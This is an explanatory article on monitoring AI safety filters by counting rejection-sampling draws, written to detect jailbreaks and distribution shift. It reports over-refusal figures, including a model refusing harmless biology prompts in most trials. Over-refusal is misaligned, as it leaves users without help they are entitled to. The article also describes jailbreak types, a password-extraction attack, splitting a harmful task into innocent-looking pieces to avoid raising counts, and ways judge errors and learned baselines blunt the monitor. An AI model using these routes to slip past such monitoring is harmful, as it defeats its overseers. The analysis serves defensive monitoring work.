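# Sampling Cost as a Warning Signal for Jailbreaks and Distribution Shift

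## Sampling until a response is acceptable

Rejection sampling is a way to make a language model safer without retraining it. A system draws a response from the model, tests it, and shows it to the user only if it passes. Otherwise, the system discards the response and draws another. Each draw takes computing time, but the number of draws is also informative, because a model that seldom produces acceptable responses to a prompt will need many tries before one passes. A rising count might therefore warn an operator that someone is attacking the system, or that users have begun to send inputs unlike those its developers tuned it on. Systems that reject and redraw already exist, but no study appears to have tested the whole idea, from counting draws to raising an alarm with a known error rate. The support for it comes from theory and from experiments that each cover a part.

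### Why one prompt gets many responses

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is why asking ChatGPT the same question several times gives different answers, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A setting called temperature controls how sharply the probabilities favour the most likely tokens, according to documentation from the AI company Mistral. *The temperature parameter* (2026), a University of New Mexico teaching page, shows a model suggesting an unconventional name for a cat three times at each temperature. At 0.2, all three answers are "Sir Whiskerflame", with or without "von Purrington". At 0.7, one of the three is "Sir Whiskerflame of the Midnight Snack".

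At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the response should be the same every time. In practice it sometimes varies, and Thinking Machines attributes most of this variation to server load. The number of requests a server processes together changes the order of some additions, which changes the rounding. This produces too little variety for rejection sampling, because a second draw will usually return the response that just failed.

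Safety behaviour also varies from one sample to the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small open models, twenty times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 complete ones, so the model's compliance with that prompt can only be described as a rate.

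### Draw, test, redraw

Call the model whose responses the system filters the base model, whether or not it has had safety training. The acceptance test can be a simple rule (the response must not contain a certain password) or a second model acting as judge. For a prompt x, the system then works as follows:

1. Draw a complete response from the base model.
2. Run the acceptance test on it.
3. If the response passes, return it and stop.
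4. If it fails, discard it and go back to step 1, unless the number of draws has reached a preset cap. At the cap, abstain: return no answer, or a fixed message.

Without the cap, this is the definition in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025). Practical systems need the cap. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) analysed a filter that lets a failing response through once in a hundred million tries to prevent an endless loop, and noted that some prompts might then take a hundred million draws on average. In their experiments, they stopped at four draws and returned the least toxic response rather than abstaining.

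Two quantities describe what happens. The acceptance probability p(x) is the chance that one response drawn for prompt x is acceptable. The sample count N is the number of responses drawn up to and including the first one accepted. Suppose for the moment that the acceptance test makes no mistakes. What counts as acceptable still matters a great deal. If only refusals pass, Larsen's request for harmful instructions has a p(x) of about 3/20, or 0.15. If partial answers pass too, it is 12/20, or 0.6. (Both are rough figures, since his twenty draws mix four temperatures.)

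The mathematics of N is short. For N to equal n, the first n − 1 draws must fail and the next must pass. If the draws are independent, then, writing p for p(x),

P(N = n) = (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ · p.

This is the geometric distribution, which also describes how many rolls of a die it takes to get a six. The system always makes a first draw, and with probability 1 − p that draw fails and the system is back where it started. So the mean number of draws, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. This derivation assumes that p stays the same from draw to draw. If the system pastes the failed response back into the prompt and asks for something better, it has changed the prompt, and the formula no longer holds.

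The procedure also preserves the relative probabilities of acceptable responses. If the base model produces an acceptable response y with probability π(y), the system returns y with probability π(y)(1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …), which equals π(y)/p. Unacceptable responses are never returned. This is aligned sampling, which means drawing from the base model's responses restricted to the acceptable ones. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) relies on the same fact, applied to one token at a time.

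### Two prompts

Take an ordinary prompt with p = 0.8 and a troublesome one with p = 0.05. The first needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 draws on average, the second 1/0.05 = 20. The chance that the system is still without an acceptable response after n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Draws so far | p = 0.8 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 60% |
| 20 | practically zero | 36% |

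The averages are far apart, but a single count can mislead. The troublesome prompt passes on the first draw one time in twenty, and then it looks ordinary. Half of its runs end within 14 draws, and about one in ten goes past 45. A cap on draws also lowers the average. With a cap of 10, the system abstains on the troublesome prompt 60% of the time and averages about 8 draws, compared with 20 without a cap. An operator who looked only at average draws would underestimate the trouble, so the record must include abstentions too.

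In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2024) ran a loop of this kind on a real attack. They gave a customer-service bot a password and told it to keep the password secret, then found a prompt that extracted it in 20 of 100 draws. Next they had six copies of a language model vote on every response to that prompt, and redrew whenever four or more disapproved. Getting 1,000 approved responses took 1,137 draws, or 1.14 per approved response. Of the 137 rejected responses, 136 were unsafe, and the voters approved another 32 unsafe ones, so about 15% of all draws were unsafe.

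That result should lower expectations for sampling cost as a warning signal. An attack that works one time in six or seven is a serious failure for an unfiltered bot, but here it added only about a seventh of a draw to the minimum of one. Because the count reflects how often the model fails on a prompt, a dangerous prompt can have a high p(x) and therefore a low count.

### Best-of-n and other relatives

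Best-of-n sampling, as *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes it, draws n responses, scores them all with a reward model (a model that predicts how good a response is), and returns the one with the highest score. It makes n draws whatever the prompt, so the number of draws gives no warning. The only sign of trouble is the share of the n responses that fail, which an operator can see only by running a pass-or-fail test on all of them. With n = 20, the ordinary prompt above would show about 4 failures and the troublesome one about 19. That is good evidence, but it takes twenty draws on every harmless prompt, where rejection sampling needs 1.25 on average. A bigger n is also not always better. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose and then fell as n grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad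 response that the reward model overrates.

The term "rejection sampling" can be misleading. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) points out that well-known papers from Anthropic and on Meta's Llama 2 use it for keeping the top few of N responses, which is a form of best-of-n.

Some systems fall in between. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) describes a system that tests each step of a model's reasoning and draws a replacement only after a rejection. If it reaches the cap on draws, it keeps the highest-scoring candidate. The number of draws is informative up to the cap, though the user gets an answer even if no candidate passes. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* uses an algorithm that draws a fixed batch of candidate tokens and takes the first that passes. The amount of computation stays the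 same, but the position of the first passing candidate follows the geometric law and can be logged.

The formula N ≈ 1/p(x) applies to sampling whole responses, and filtering by step or by token changes what the count means. Botta and colleagues imagine a generator that writes zeros and ones at random, where only a string of all zeros is acceptable. For strings of length ten, rejecting whole strings takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings on average. With a perfect check after each digit, the generator needs an average of two tries per position, or twenty digits in all. Early filtering therefore avoids nearly all of the extra sampling, which also removes most of the visible signal.

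### What might push the acceptance probability down

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around an AI system's safeguards and make it produce harmful content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several kinds: writing the request in Morse code, translating it into a language that is rare in the training data, or opening with a string of made-up examples in which harmful questions get helpful answers. The report adds that many current models resist most known methods, but that people keep finding new ones. Safety training puts most of the probability on refusals and harmless answers, and a working jailbreak shifts some of it to harmful answers. Unless the jailbreak also causes the acceptance test to pass those harmful answers, more draws fail and N goes up.

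An attacker can evade this warning signal completely by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. For instance, they could ask in one conversation how to reach a car's ignition switch and in another which wires need to touch. Each answer is acceptable on its own, so p(x) stays high and the sample count doesn't rise.

A distribution shift is a change in a system's inputs away from those its developers trained and tuned it on, and it can happen without an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data, so p(x) could fall across thousands of sincere questions when a service opens in a new country. If the model handles the new inputs well, however, N will not change. Unfamiliar text can also affect the acceptance test as much as the model. Botta and colleagues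 expect a verifier's accuracy to depend on how far its input lies from its training data, so a higher N shows that more responses are failing the test but does not identify the cause.

### Where to put the alarm

The proposal is to record N for every prompt and raise an alarm when the counts are higher than chance would explain. An operator could do this at three levels.

For a single prompt, the system can respond while it is still sampling, by stopping early or referring the case to a person, but it has only a few samples to judge from. Over a user's session, it can add up the number of samples each prompt took, which could expose someone who tries many jailbreaks even if no single attempt stands out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers already monitor user interactions for signs of malicious use so that they can cut off the users responsible, and warns that this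 enforcement can also hinder useful safety research.

To look for a distribution shift, the system can track the average count across all traffic. If every prompt had p = 0.8, the average over 10,000 prompts would seldom differ from 1.25 by more than about 0.01, so a rise to 1.30 would be easy to see. A lone attacker would change the average too little to be noticed.

Such an alarm can be judged by its false-alarm rate, its power, and its detection delay. Suppose an operator flags a prompt when its first three draws all fail, and the chance that a draw succeeds is p = 0.8 for ordinary prompts and p = 0.05 for attacks. The false-alarm rate, here the share of ordinary prompts that get flagged, is 0.2³ = 0.8%. The power, the share of attacks that get flagged, is 0.95³ ≈ 86%. The detection delay is three draws. Waiting for five failures instead lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.03%, but it also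 lowers the power to 77% and lengthens the delay to five draws.

The better rule depends on how rare attacks are. If a million prompts include a thousand attacks, the three-failure rule catches about 857 attacks and wrongly flags about 8,000 ordinary prompts, while the five-failure rule catches about 774 and wrongly flags about 320. In real traffic, ordinary prompts do not all have the same p(x). A sincere question on a sensitive subject might have p = 0.3, and the three-failure rule would flag it about a third of the time.

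## What theory says about a prompt that needs many samples

Plain rejection sampling needs an average of 1/p(x) draws to get an acceptable response, where p(x) is the probability that a single response to prompt x is acceptable. Whether a high count is a useful warning depends on what a small p(x) means, whether a better sampler can avoid needing so many draws, and what makes p(x) small. There are good theoretical answers to the first two questions and a partial answer to the third.

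### The cost in bits

The acceptance probability also measures a distance. Aligned sampling changes the base model's distribution over responses, and the usual measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, take responses from the new distribution, ask how many times likelier each one has become, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Aligned sampling raises the probability of an acceptable response y from π(y) to π(y)/p, so every acceptable response becomes likelier by the same factor, 1/p. Summing over the acceptable responses,

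KL(aligned ‖ base) = Σ (π(y)/p) · log[(π(y)/p) / π(y)] = log(1/p) = −log p.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) derive this identity in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. It is 0.32 bits for a prompt with p = 0.8, 4.3 for one with p = 0.05, and 10 for one with p = 0.001. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of draws.

The same authors show that no other way of making the model always acceptable changes it less. If q is any distribution that produces only acceptable responses, then

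KL(q ‖ base) = KL(q ‖ aligned) + KL(aligned ‖ base),

and the first term on the right cannot be negative. So −log p is the smallest change, by this measure, that would make the model behave acceptably every time on that prompt. This is the best theoretical argument for watching the sample count. A prompt that costs ten bits is one where the model's own behaviour is a long way from acceptable, whatever method the operator uses to correct it.

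Kim and colleagues prove that training a model to match the aligned distribution, which would remove the need for sampling, is impossible in general unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). Their example is a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, with a test that checks the solution. The aligned distribution contains only solvable puzzles. To reproduce it one token at a time, a model would have to determine whether a puzzle was solvable before writing any of the solution, which is the hard problem. The example is artificial, but there is also a practical obstacle, because fine-tuning never brings the probability of a bad response to exactly zero.

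### A big change per response, a tiny one per token

Ten bits spread over a 500-token response is 0.02 bits per token. Developers often judge a language model by its loss per token, the average negative log-probability it gives each token of a test text. Welbl and colleagues calculated that filtering can change this loss only slightly.

The filter lets a failing text through with a small probability ε. If the model writes text y with probability π(y) and the filter accepts it with probability c(y), the filtered system produces y with probability π(y)c(y)/Z, where Z is the average of c over everything the model writes. Since c(y) is at least ε and Z is at most 1, this probability is at least επ(y). Loss is the negative logarithm of probability, so the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. With ε at one in a hundred million and n = 500, the limit is 0.037, compared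 with a loss of 2.40 for the unfiltered model.

The bound holds for any classifier. The authors point out that a filter that flagged every text mentioning female actors would satisfy it, so a small change in loss is no evidence that a filter is harmless. An operator also can't use loss in place of the sample count, because a filter can discard nearly everything the model writes on some subject while barely changing the loss.

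The ε in this result is a property of the filter and differs from p(x). A filter with a tiny ε may still accept most responses to most prompts. If the acceptance test is strict, ε is zero and the bound is uninformative.

### Can a better method avoid the cost?

Theorists discuss this question in terms of coverage, which is how much probability the base model already gives to good responses. Huang and colleagues measure it by drawing responses from a better distribution and averaging the ratio of each response's probability under that distribution to its probability under the base model. A high average means poor coverage. If the better distribution is aligned sampling, the ratio is 1/p for every response, so the average, called the coverage coefficient C, is also 1/p, the expected number of draws.

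They then prove a limit on every method that works by drawing responses from the base model and scoring them with an imperfect reward model, even if it can draw as many as it likes. For any such method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there is a case in which the method's average reward falls short of the better distribution's by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²),

where ε² now stands for the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's responses. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε² is 0.001, the error of a reward model that is completely wrong about one response in a thousand and right about the rest. With p = 0.05 the shortfall is at least 0.035. With p = 0.001 it is at least 0.25. The reason is easy to see: if only one response in a thousand is good, the responses that the reward model wrongly praises can be as common as the ones that deserve praise,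 and more sampling brings in more of both.

This is a worst-case result, and it limits the quality of the answer rather than the number of draws. With a perfect reward model, the bound falls to zero. The result gives operators a second reason to monitor for high sample counts, because they have more reason to doubt that a response should have passed if it did so only after hundreds of failures.

Huang and colleagues concluded that best-of-n is generally inferior to a more complicated method of their own. Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute this in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They measure success by how often a response beats one from the base model, and the reward model's error by how often it misjudges such comparisons. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal. The disagreement is about how to choose among the candidates,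 and Sriraman and Block also note that n must be very large if the base model puts little probability on good responses. When rewards are pass or fail, as they are here, their measure of success agrees with that of Huang and colleagues up to a constant factor.

Suppose a method draws independent responses, can stop at any point, and always returns an acceptable response from those it drew. If each response is acceptable with probability p and the method draws T responses, then by Wald's identity the expected number of acceptable ones is p times the expected value of T. The method needs at least one, so the expected value of T is at least 1/p. Rejection sampling needs exactly 1/p draws on average, so no such method needs fewer.

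Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*. They study how to make a model's outputs follow chosen proportions, such as equal numbers of men and women in pictures of doctors, when the user can only query the model. If category i should appear with probability νᵢ and the model produces it with probability pᵢ, the minimum expected number of queries per output is Σ νᵢ/pᵢ for a method that does not know the pᵢ. If "acceptable" is the only category wanted, this becomes 1/p. Their bound for methods that know the pᵢ in advance also gives 1/p in this case, so knowing how hard a prompt is does not reduce the minimum expected number of queries.

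The result assumes that the draws are independent, the prompt stays the same, the labels are correct, and the output must meet the target exactly. Jiang and colleagues also show that no method can both meet the target exactly for every possible set of rates and guarantee that it will finish within a fixed number of queries. A system that caps its queries must therefore sometimes abstain or return something it should not.

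*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses the fact that if p, the probability that a single draw is acceptable, is at least γ, then (1/γ) · ln(1/η) draws are enough to include an acceptable response with probability 1 − η. For a prompt with p = 0.05, a cap of 93 draws is therefore enough to keep abstentions below 1%, while a prompt with p = 0.001 needs a cap of about 4,600. The theory assumes that p is at least γ for practically every prompt, and an attacker who can push p towards zero breaks that assumption.

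### Samplers that need fewer draws

Many methods use fewer than 1/p draws by dropping one of the assumptions above, which in each case changes what the count means.

One option is to sample from a different model. Kim and colleagues wanted 30-token texts containing the word "amazing" from Gemma-2B, a small open model. The original model produced one about once in 435 tries. They trained a copy to move towards the aligned distribution, then ran rejection sampling on it, which succeeded 41.6% of the time. In a second task, which was to continue a story with a gloomy opening and give it a very positive last sentence, the acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%.

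For a trained copy, the identity from the start of this section gains a term:

KL(aligned ‖ copy) = KL(aligned ‖ output) − log(copy's acceptance rate).

The left side is how far the copy is from the ideal. Part of that gap remains as distortion in the output the user receives, and the rest appears as extra draws. The sample count measures only the extra draws, so the output can be badly distorted even when the count is low. For example, asking the model for the word "amazing" raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the texts became more alike and the word clustered near the beginning. An operator who adds "be careful" to a chatbot's standing instructions could likewise lower the counts while changing the answers.

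A second option is to learn what rewards to expect. With graded rewards, a better response should become more likely, but a mediocre one should remain possible. Rejection sampling handles this by comparing each candidate with the highest reward that could occur. If candidates rarely come near that maximum, the sampler rejects almost all of them. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares candidates with a learned baseline, an estimate of the reward they seldom exceed from the current point in the generation. The paper reports 12.5 times fewer queries than rejection sampling for similar results.

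That figure comes from a toy problem, a two-dimensional mixture of bell curves. On a real language model (LLaDA, which generates text by refining a whole draft rather than writing from left to right), the saving was 20 to 40% compared with best-of-n. The figure doesn't conflict with the 1/p bound, because rejection sampling with a pass-or-fail test already accepts every acceptable response and so has no overcautious comparison to relax.

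A learned baseline would also make the sample count a poor warning signal. It lowers the acceptance threshold wherever it predicts low rewards, which is where a plain sampler would need more samples. If the baseline is much too low for an unfamiliar prompt, the sampler filters out almost nothing and the count stays low.

The third option is to check the response while the model is writing it. The earlier example of a generator that must write ten zeros showed how much sampling this can save, given a perfect check after each digit. But it can also make the sampling less accurate, as Botta and colleagues show with another example. Suppose a random generator must write three binary digits, at least one of them zero. Seven strings qualify, and aligned sampling returns each with probability 1/7. A digit-by-digit check rejects nothing until the generator has written 11, and then it forces a zero,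 so the system returns 110 with probability 1/4 and each of the other six strings with probability 1/8.

They also study a version that backtracks. When the check fails, the system erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most likely tokens, and continues. It can do this only a set number of times, then finishes the response without further checks. An operator could log how much of this quota each prompt uses. But the replacement tokens aren't random draws, so the geometric law does not apply, and the count stops rising once the quota is used up.

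The same requirement can thus produce very different counts:

| Requirement | Plain rejection sampling | Cheaper sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens that include "amazing" | 435 responses | 2.4 responses from a trained copy |
| A gloomy story with a happy last sentence | 200 responses | 3.3 responses from a trained copy |
| Ten zeros from a random generator | 1,024 strings | 20 digits, with a check after each |

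Counts from different samplers are not comparable. An average of 3.3 draws might mean that the base model behaves acceptably 30% of the time, or that it does so once in 200 tries and the draws come from a substitute model trained to do so more often. An operator has to measure the normal range again after retraining the model, editing its system prompt, or moving the check from responses to tokens. The operator could keep a stable record by running plain rejection sampling from a frozen copy of the base model on a small share of the traffic, though those prompts would need the full number of draws.

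Training could also make distribution shift easier to detect. A model trained on familiar inputs would need few draws for them, but many more for new inputs if the training didn't carry over. This is a conjecture, since the experiments in the table measured acceptance only on the tasks the copies were trained for.

### How a longer attack could lower p(x)

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) offer an account of how an attacker could reduce p(x). They score each response from −1 for bad behaviour to +1 for good, and study how low a prompt can push the average score. They call the results behaviour expectation bounds. If every acceptable response scores +1 and every other response −1, the average is 2p(x) − 1, so a prompt that lowers the average also lowers p(x).

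Their main idea is to treat the model as a mixture of two writers, one who behaves well and one who behaves badly, with the bad one having a small weight α. The prompt then acts as evidence about which of them is writing. If each sentence of an adversarial prompt is e^β times likelier to come from the bad writer, then by Bayes' rule k such sentences change the odds on the bad writer to

α/(1 − α) · e^(βk).

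If the good writer's responses are always acceptable and the bad writer's never are, then p(x) = 1/(1 + odds), and the expected number of draws is 1 + odds. In the table below, the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and double with each sentence. In the last column, the bad writer produces an acceptable response 5% of the time.

| Adversarial sentences | Mean draws, bad writer never acceptable | Mean draws, bad writer acceptable 5% of the time |
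|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 34 | 13 |
| 20 | 1,050 | 20 |

The average sample count rises slowly at first, then steeply. After ten sentences the model behaves badly about half the time, but the count is still only 2. Safety training gives limited protection because the prompt length an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. If training makes the bad writer a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only ten more sentences. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which makes a behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model vulnerable to a long enough prompt.

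Whether the theorem applies to real attacks depends mainly on its assumption that the two writers stay distinguishable, so that every new sentence adds evidence. A model that has learned to refuse after any amount of harmful lead-in breaks that assumption, and its p(x) would level off. Chat systems also mark which text the user wrote, and a user's bad sentences are weaker evidence about how the assistant will reply. The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it and fit it into the model's context window. If β were 0.01 and α one in a billion, reaching even odds would take about 2,000 sentences.

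The theory fits some jailbreaks better than others. A prompt that opens with a long string of made-up examples closely resembles the accumulating evidence in the theory. A short request in Morse code may well lower p(x), but not through accumulating evidence, and the theory doesn't predict how the sample count would grow in that case.

### From a high count to an attack

For a sampler that draws whole responses independently and filters them exactly, a low p(x) provably implies a high average number of samples. Inferring a low p(x) from a high count is a statistical inference, and often a safe one. A prompt with p = 0.8, for example, fails nine times in a row only about once in two million tries. The theorems don't support a further inference from a low p(x) to an attack, because none of them involves who wrote the prompt or why. In the two-writer model, a novelist who pastes in twenty pages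 of a violent story shifts the odds just as an attacker would.

A prompt can also need many samples just because it is badly worded. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to invent patients, in batches of 50, whose home ZIP codes were spread evenly over four bands of a US index of social vulnerability. When the prompt named a band, the model chose a ZIP code in that band only about 35% of the time, and matching the even spread exactly took 21.4 queries per patient. When the prompt instead named a random county and left out the index, matching it took 1.7 queries per patient. The model and the target spread were the same in both cases, and neither prompt was an attack.

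## How refusals and judging errors change the signal

The sample count depends on both the model and the acceptance test. If an operator changes what counts as acceptable, different prompts will look difficult. If the test sometimes passes bad responses, the average count has an upper limit.

### Does a refusal pass?

A harmlessness test passes any response without harmful content, including "I can't help with that." A helpfulness test also requires the response to do what the user asked, so a refusal fails. Operators can build either test from existing tools. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, a model that checks chatbot conversations for unsafe content and labels each response for safety and for whether it is a refusal. Operators can use the safety label alone as a harmlessness test, or also reject refusals to get a rough helpfulness test.

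Suppose a model's response to a prompt is harmful with probability h, harmless but unhelpful (usually a refusal) with probability r, and both harmless and helpful with probability g. If the tests make no mistakes, the mean count is 1/(r + g) under the harmlessness test and 1/g under the helpfulness test. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | h | r | g | Mean N, harmlessness test | Mean N, helpfulness test |
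|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 0% | 5% | 95% | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Plainly harmful request that the model refuses | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1.01 | always hits the cap |
| Successful jailbreak | 90% | 10% | 0% | 10 | always hits the cap |
| Harmless question that the model wrongly refuses | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar topic | 2% | 38% | 60% | 1.02 | 1.67 |

The harmlessness test gives no signal when the model refuses an attack, because a refusal is harmless. The operator loses an early warning, since someone could try fifty jailbreaks and the count would stay near 1 until one worked. The helpfulness test does flag failed attacks, but it gives the same result for successful ones. It also flags over-refusal, which could cause many alarms about innocent users. In *RefusalBench* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology prompts in 91.7% of trials.

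The helpfulness test also takes more draws. With a cap of 20 draws, the average rises from 1.05 to 1.24 if one prompt in a hundred is a plainly harmful request and the rest are ordinary questions.

A system that samples under the helpfulness test can also record when the first harmless response appears. This gives the same count as sampling under the harmlessness test, because every response that passes the helpfulness test would also pass the harmlessness test. A refused attack then has a harmlessness count of 1 and a helpfulness count at the cap, while a successful jailbreak has a harmlessness count of about 10 and a helpfulness count at the cap. A harmless question that the model always refuses would still have the same counts as a refused attack.

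Some developers now train models towards a definition between these two. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI scores each response from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the scores. A harmful response gets zero, however useful it is. A bare refusal scores low, but a refusal that gives reasons and suggests safe alternatives can score well. If an acceptance test required a minimum combined score, a well-written refusal of a harmful request would pass on the first draw. One of a harmless request might also pass, which would hide some over-refusal.

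Small changes in wording can determine whether a model refuses. In the same paper, OpenAI's o3 model gave a full answer to a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information. If o3 did so consistently, and the harmlessness test counted the full answer as harmful, the test would give a high count for the innocent-sounding version and a count of 1 for the suspicious one.

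*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that a model writes from requests that the provider's classifier blocks. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, the classifier blocked 17.4% of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. If a classifier blocks a prompt before the model writes anything, redrawing will probably repeat the block. Under a helpfulness test, the count would then hit the cap without providing any information about p(x).

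### Errors put a ceiling on the count

Now suppose the test makes mistakes. It passes a good response with probability t and a bad one with probability f. A drawn response is good with probability p and then passes with probability t, or it is bad with probability 1 − p and then passes with probability f. The observed acceptance rate is therefore

a = pt + (1 − p)f.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, both use this formula. If the draws are independent and the test's errors are too, N still follows the geometric distribution, but its mean is now 1/a instead of 1/p. The share of accepted responses that are bad is (1 − p)f/a. With t = 1 and f = 0.05:

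| p | Mean N, perfect test | Mean N, this test | Share of accepted responses that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10.3 | 49% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 16.8 | 83% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% |
| 0 | never stops | 20 | 100% |

The mean count cannot exceed 1/f, which is 20 here, even if the model has no chance of producing an acceptable response. In the terms of the previous section, this test can measure at most 4.3 bits of difficulty. An operator who looked only at the count would see little difference between a prompt that should take 1,000 draws and one that should take 100.

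An operator who knew t and f could try to undo the errors by solving for p:

p = (a − f)/(t − f).

This works well for easy prompts and badly for hard ones. If a is 0.06 and f is 0.05, p is about 0.01, but if f is really 0.06, p is zero. An operator would need to know f very precisely to distinguish a model that rarely behaves acceptably from one that never does.

Errors in the other direction, where the test rejects good responses, raise the count even when the responses are no worse. If p stays at 0.8 but t falls from 1 to 0.6, the mean count rises from 1.23 to 2.04. It would rise by the same amount if the test were unchanged and p fell to 0.46. Helpfulness tests are especially prone to this error if they use a crude refusal detector. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a detector based on stock phrases agreed with human labels only 80% of the time and found more refusals than people did.

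If t and f are equal, the count contains no information about p. Bae found this when replaying stored answers from a small Llama model to 414 hard questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. The judge was a reward model called ArmorRM, with its threshold set so that 5% of wrong answers would pass. About 5% of right answers passed too, so the acceptance rate was about 0.05 for every question. With an average of two attempts per question, the system accepted a right answer to 1.0% of the questions and a wrong answer to 7.8%.

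The value of f also depends on which model generates the responses. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Its original tests miss some bugs that a larger set of tests catches. The original tests passed 1.5% of the incorrect programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across the 17 models, this error rate rose closely with accuracy. If f were 0.31 for every prompt, the mean count could not exceed 3.2. If safety judges behave the same way, upgrading the base model could flatten the warning signal unless the operator also upgrades the judge.

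### Why a late acceptance deserves less trust

For a single prompt with a fixed p, draws are independent, so a response accepted on the fifteenth try is exactly as likely to be bad as one accepted on the first. But an operator doesn't know p, and a long run of failures before an acceptance is evidence that p is low, in which case a larger share of accepted responses are bad.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that 99% of prompts have p = 0.8, the other 1% have p = 0.05, and the test has t = 1 and f = 0.05 as before. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted response is bad:

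| Accepted on draw | Chance that the response is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 6 | 37% |
| 10 | 49% |

By the sixth draw, most ordinary prompts already have an accepted response, and most of the remaining prompts are troublesome. A system could reasonably withhold a response accepted this late, or send it to a person for review, even though it passed the same test as every other accepted response.

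Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming tasks. They drew 200 programs per HumanEval task from several models and studied a system that kept trying until a program passed the original tests. As they allowed more attempts, a growing share of the programs that passed were wrong. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the remaining tasks a wrong program was more likely to pass. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama models.

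They also calculated the best cap on the number of attempts. A correct program earned one point, and a wrong program that passed the tests lost points. With a penalty of four points, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though computing time carried no penalty. The same reasoning would favour a low cap in safety applications, where a bad response can do far more harm than a good one does good.

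There is also a theoretical bound. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, consider a safety model that scores each response from 0 to 1 and passes it if the score is at least b. They prove that the unsafe share of accepted responses is at most

ε²/(b²a),

where ε² is the mean squared error of the safety scores on that prompt and a is the acceptance rate. Since the mean count is 1/a, this limit rises in proportion to the mean count. With ε² = 0.01 and b = 0.95, it is 1.4% for a prompt that averages 1.25 draws and 11% for one that averages 10. The true share may be much lower. But the guarantee gets weaker as the count rises.

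Raising the cap doesn't help with this problem. Iyengar shows that the chance of getting a good response is the good share of accepted responses multiplied by the chance that anything is accepted. For the prompt with p = 0.05, a cap of 10 gives a good response 33% of the time, a bad one 31% and an abstention 36%. A cap of 100 gives a good response 51% of the time and a bad one 49%, with almost no abstentions. The extra draws replace abstentions with good and bad responses in almost equal numbers.

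Judging errors also make a helpfulness test riskier than a harmlessness test. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time, and either test wrongly passes 5% of harmful responses. With a harmlessness test, the system nearly always returns the first refusal, and the user gets a harmful response about once in 2,000 attempts. With a helpfulness test, the system rejects refusals and keeps drawing, so with a cap of 20 draws the user gets a harmful response about once in 100 attempts. An operator who wants to use the helpfulness count as a signal can avoid this by setting a very low cap, or by returning a refusal whenever the model has written one and the first passing response comes late.

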